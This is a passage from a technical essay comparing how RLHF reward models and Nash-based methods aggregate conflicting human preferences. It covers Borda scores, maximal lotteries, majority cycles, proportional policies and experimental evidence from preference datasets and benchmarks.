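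A contest between policies is poorly suited to making a policy match the raters' vote shares. Suppose y wins 60% of the votes against one other response, and we want the policy to give y 60% of the time. If the payoff for winning is at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for losing is lower, the best strategy is always to give y. The equilibrium can be a mixture only if the payoffs for winning and losing are both lower than for a tie or both higher, and then the game no longer rewards a policy for being preferred.

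The theorem concerns changes to the payoff, but a KL penalty can also produce mixtures. If the reference policy gives every response equal probability and the votes follow a BT model, RLHF with τ = 1 makes each response's probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the ratio of their votes. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so this match wouldn't hold in practice.

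### The case against proportionality

A proportional policy picks answers at random, regardless of which user wants which answer. If 80% of users want one answer and 20% want another, always giving the first satisfies 80% of users, while a proportional policy satisfies 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, on average. Proportionality never gives more people their first choice, on average, than always giving the most popular answer. Its advantage is that everyone gets their favourite some of the time, which matters more for songs or stories than for a question someone asks once.

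A proportional policy doesn't solve the Pell Grant problem either. It would mention the grant in one conversation in five, whoever was asking, so a low-income student would still miss the information four times out of five. Average utility would be 0.48, barely above the 0.46 from never mentioning the grant, while always mentioning it would give 0.58.

The objection is stronger when a minority wants something that most people find harmful. Suppose 5% of raters like answers that insult an ethnic group, and the other 95% consider them harmful. These answers win at least 5% of votes against anything else, so a proportional method would have to produce them in up to one conversation in 20, and 19 of every 20 people who received one would object to it. Population-proportional alignment counts only first choices, so the strength of the majority's objection makes no difference. A developer could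 exclude harmful answers first and apply proportionality to the rest, but someone would have to decide which answers are harmful without relying on the voting rule.

Raters may also disagree because they make mistakes. If all raters slightly prefer the correct answer but choose it only 60% of the time, preference matching would give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which learns a range of possible scores for each response. A developer can then be cautious where raters disagree by ranking responses by the low end of their ranges. The researchers tested this on votes that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of these prompts. Ranking by the low end reduced this to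 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But this ranking can give a small group something close to a veto, and the learned ranges depend partly on the model's assumptions because votes don't generally show how strongly people feel.

Another option, described by Halpern and colleagues, is to show several answers side by side or choose among several policies according to the user's stated preferences, so that no single policy has to suit everybody. A college-admissions chatbot that asked about family income could mention the grant to low-income students and leave it out for the rest. Average utility in the example would then be 0.62, higher than with either fixed answer. But personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also does nothing for people outside the conversation, such as the targets of an insulting answer.

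## How often the two rules differ in practice

In most of the examples so far, Borda's rule and the maximal lottery disagree. They may disagree much less often on real votes, and their disagreement matters only if trained models behave as the proofs predict.

### Do reward models follow Borda scores?

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the Borda result on simulated votes. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 always had a utility of a. Those from 0.8 upwards had a utility of 2a in half the votes and zero in the other half, and the reward model's input didn't include which half a vote came from. Every alternative therefore had an average utility of a, so a method that scored alternatives by average utility would score those near 1 highest.

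The Borda scores are different:

- Below 0.8, the score is a + 0.1. The alternative beats everything below it, and beats the top fifth half of the time.
- From 0.8 upwards, the score is 0.45 + 0.5 · (a − 0.8). The alternative beats the bottom four fifths only half of the time.

The Borda score rises to 0.9, drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8, and ends at 0.55. The learned scores closely match this pattern and differ from average utility.

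This is good evidence that BT fitting doesn't track average utility, but it doesn't show that BT fitting follows Borda's rule in particular, because Copeland scores for the same votes would also climb to 0.9 and then drop, to 0.4. The set-up is also close to the ideal case in the proof, since alternatives differ in only one number and any number of votes can be simulated.

The second experiment used text. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models, all based on the language model Llama-2-7B, on the HH-RLHF dataset. One learned from helpfulness labels, one from harmlessness labels and one from both. The test used the trick prompts mentioned in the previous section, 187 in all, each with one safe and one harmful answer:

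| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% (98 pairs) | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% (7 pairs) | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% (47 pairs) | 68.2% |

The combined model falls roughly halfway between the other two. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by the Borda result, because a harmful answer is often the more helpful one, and its helpfulness can outweigh the harm once the labels are pooled. But the same would happen under almost any rule that pools votes. If 90% of helpfulness labels and 20% of harmlessness labels favoured the harmful answer, it would win 55% of the combined vote, and Copeland's rule and NLHF would choose it too. The test would have needed at least three answers to each prompt to distinguish the rules.

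The hidden context here was the labelling instruction, not the raters' values, and the researchers had to hide it themselves. In the original data, most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests and most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model trained on both could tell from the prompt which standard applied, and it judged each answer accordingly. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. (When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original human label, the two agreed 63% of the time.)

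So a reward model can sometimes recover context that looks hidden. The same could happen with raters' values if people vote on answers to their own prompts, since a prompt's language or topic is a clue to who wrote it. BT fitting would then combine votes within groups of similar users more than across the whole population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in utility a reward model could explain from the text alone. In one version of their method, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for a mixture of the two. A developer could use this figure to detect hidden context, but not to tell whether a different voting rule would change the result.

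### Does Nash training reach the maximal lottery?

In their favourite-colour experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared each method's results with the predicted ones. They started from copies of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and simulated 2,048 votes for each population. They trained one copy as a reward model and used it to train a second copy by RLHF. They trained another policy with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method. They trained both policies without a KL penalty.

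| Simulated voters | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 prefer red to blue, 3 prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| 2 rank red ≻ green ≻ blue, 3 rank blue ≻ red ≻ green | Red | Blue |
| 1 each: red ≻ green ≻ blue, green ≻ blue ≻ red, blue ≻ red ≻ green | Green | About a third each |

Where the table lists a single colour, the policy produced that colour almost every time. Adding green, which is nobody's favourite, switched RLHF's output from blue to red, while self-play still produced the majority's choice. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so RLHF's tendency to produce green was an accident of sampling or training.

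Both methods did what the theory predicts, but the test was easy. In the second population, blue beats red 60 to 40, while red has the higher Borda score, 0.70 to 0.60. With about 680 votes on each pair, the standard error of a win rate is under two percentage points, so neither gap was likely to disappear by chance, though a 51–49 majority easily could have.

Self-play also had the advantage of looking up the actual vote shares in the dataset, which it couldn't do in ordinary use, whereas RLHF relied on a learned reward model. Any answer that wasn't one of the colours automatically lost to one that was. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can find the maximal lottery when it has the right margins and a short list of answers. It doesn't test a learned preference model, whose errors can distort the lottery.

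### How common should cycles be?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* estimates that about 6% of possible populations have a majority cycle among three responses. The estimate assumes that every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, which gives an exact figure of 1/16 for a large population.

Counting only cycles understates how often the rules differ, because the Condorcet winner can also have a lower Borda score than another response. Under the same assumption, and with equal sampling of the three responses, this happens in 1/12 of populations. Including cycles, RLHF and NLHF without a penalty differ in 7/48 of populations, or about 15%, and choose the same response in the rest.

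Real populations don't come from a uniform draw, though. The two rules will differ less often than this when raters mostly agree, and may differ more often on prompts that divide people into several camps.

With many responses, the paper's results look much worse for reward models. It considers n responses and a fixed number of raters, at least three, who each draw a ranking at random. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

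1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A similar bound holds when some responses are better than others and raters draw their rankings from a Luce model, the weighted place-by-place draw described in the first section. (The weights must stay within fixed limits as n grows.) The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero, roughly as n^(−1/2) with three raters and n^(−2/3) with five. The paper concludes that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences, and that NLHF will usually mix several responses.

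That conclusion depends on the number of raters being small. In the Luce model, a random rater prefers response y to response z with probability λ_y / (λ_y + λ_z), where λ is a response's weight, which is exactly a BT model. If the weights differ, a large population therefore has no cycles, and both rules choose the response with the largest weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. Three random raters still produce a majority cycle once in 30 draws, but the chance shrinks towards zero as more raters vote.

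These theorems mostly describe sampling error in small panels. They give no reason to think that a large population's values conflict in a cycle, and a method that mixed responses because of cycles in a small panel would be fitting noise.

The same problem affects counts of cycles in preference datasets. The 51/49 population has no cycle, but drawing one rater for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, as the section on majority winners showed. With 101 separate raters per pair, the majority votes still form a cycle about 24% of the time. A raw count from a dataset with three to five raters per pair could therefore be far too high. A useful estimate needs very many votes per pair, complete rankings from a large sample of people, or a comparison with the number of cycles that noise alone would produce.

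### What real votes suggest

Surveys avoid much of this difficulty because many people consider the same short list of options. In the Pew data that Shirali and colleagues used to study sampling, changing how often each option is sampled could alter the Borda winner on only 9% of the questions. The two rules can therefore disagree on at most 9% of them.

An option that wins under every sampling distribution can't lose a pairwise vote. To see this, suppose the pipeline draws almost nothing but y and z, in equal numbers. Then

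Borda(y) − Borda(z) ≈ ½ · M(y, z),

so y can stay ahead only if it doesn't lose to z. Repeating this for every z shows that, apart from ties, y is the Condorcet winner. If the search covered every possible sampling distribution, the two rules therefore agree on about 91% of the questions however the options are sampled. On the remaining 9%, they disagree under at least some distributions.

This is probably the most informative figure here, but it is based on modelled preferences between a few fixed survey answers. A language model can give many more responses to a prompt, which leaves more room for disagreement.

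Even when the two rules choose differently, their choices may be almost equally popular. In the film rankings from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, the two rules' choices did almost equally well against a random film.

Votes on chatbots also seem to produce a clear winner, at least when pooled across all prompts. Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery for a set of models on LMArena, where people vote, and it put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. No other model in the set beat it in the pooled votes, so any cycles must have been among the other models. Khalaf and colleagues also describe it as the strongest model on average, which suggests that a Borda count would favour it too.

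But this result compares models rather than responses to a single prompt, and a leaderboard that averages over prompts can cancel out cycles on individual ones. Pooling also hid differences between groups of users. Khalaf and colleagues instead looked for the lottery with the best guarantee across four language groups, and found that it spread its probability over four models.

Cycle rates can be much higher when the voters aren't people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Its "voters" were six automatic measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output. A subject counted as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so there were many chances to find one. Measures like speed and accuracy also tend to favour different models. The result matters for benchmark design but doesn't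 show how often human majorities form cycles.

### Can better results be credited to the voting rule?

Comparisons of trained models often favour Nash methods. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, for example, Nash-MD had a 60% win rate against RLHF. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count online IPO as a variant of NLHF, and they report that it produced better summaries than RLHF in a 2024 study by Calandriello and colleagues, which used the same data and a PaLM 2 judge.

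These results are weak evidence about voting rules. People supplied the training votes, but a single language model judged the summaries, so the tests don't show which summaries those people would have preferred. The methods also differed in more than their voting rules. Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and a more accurate model could improve the summaries even if all raters shared the same preferences. The same penalty weight τ also keeps an NLHF policy closer to the reference policy than it keeps an RLHF policy.

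The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Suppose the rules choose different responses on 15% of prompts, as in the uniform calculation above, and the two policies tie on the rest. Even if the Nash policy won every vote on that 15%, its overall win rate would be only 57.5%. If it won those prompts by a more realistic 60 to 40, its overall rate would be 51.5%. For an overall rate of 60%, the rules would have to differ on at least 20% of prompts, even if the Nash policy won every vote on them. The rules may differ more often when there are many possible summaries, but better learned models or training settings seem more likely to explain much of the gain.

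Ma and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the voting rule, although they use it to choose between existing AI agents for each prompt, not to train a model. In their simulations with one voter, whose preferences were consistent, the Nash method and BT fitting performed about equally well. With three or five voters, the Nash method did better, as one would expect if its advantage came from handling disagreement.

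On more realistic data the advantage was small. Ma and colleagues used RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing between language models, with ten models, 8,742 prompts and votes from three external judges. They tested the Nash method with and without a statistical correction for missing comparisons:

| Method | Margin by which the best opponent wins | Margin against the corrected Nash method |
|---|---|---|
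| Nash, corrected | 0.380 | 0 |
| BT, corrected | 0.395 | −0.010 |
| Nash, uncorrected | 0.398 | −0.016 |

In a direct contest, the corrected BT method won 49.5% of votes against the corrected Nash method. The first column favours Nash methods by design, because a Nash equilibrium minimises the margin shown there. Even so, the correction reduced that margin by 0.018, slightly more than the 0.015 gained by using the Nash method instead of BT. An exact equilibrium would have a margin of zero, so errors in estimating the votes were a much bigger problem than the choice of rule. On a second benchmark, with five simulated driving agents, the rules differed more, with margins of 0.066 for Nash and 0.099 for BT.

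To show that the voting rule caused an improvement in a trained language model, a developer would need to train both policies on the same votes, with many raters per pair, and adjust τ so that both end up equally far from the reference policy. New raters from the same population would then compare the policies' answers. Testing only the reward or preference model wouldn't be enough because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model with good aggregation properties doesn't necessarily produce a policy with those properties. If the voting rule were responsible, the improvement would appear mainly on prompts where the two rules choose different responses.
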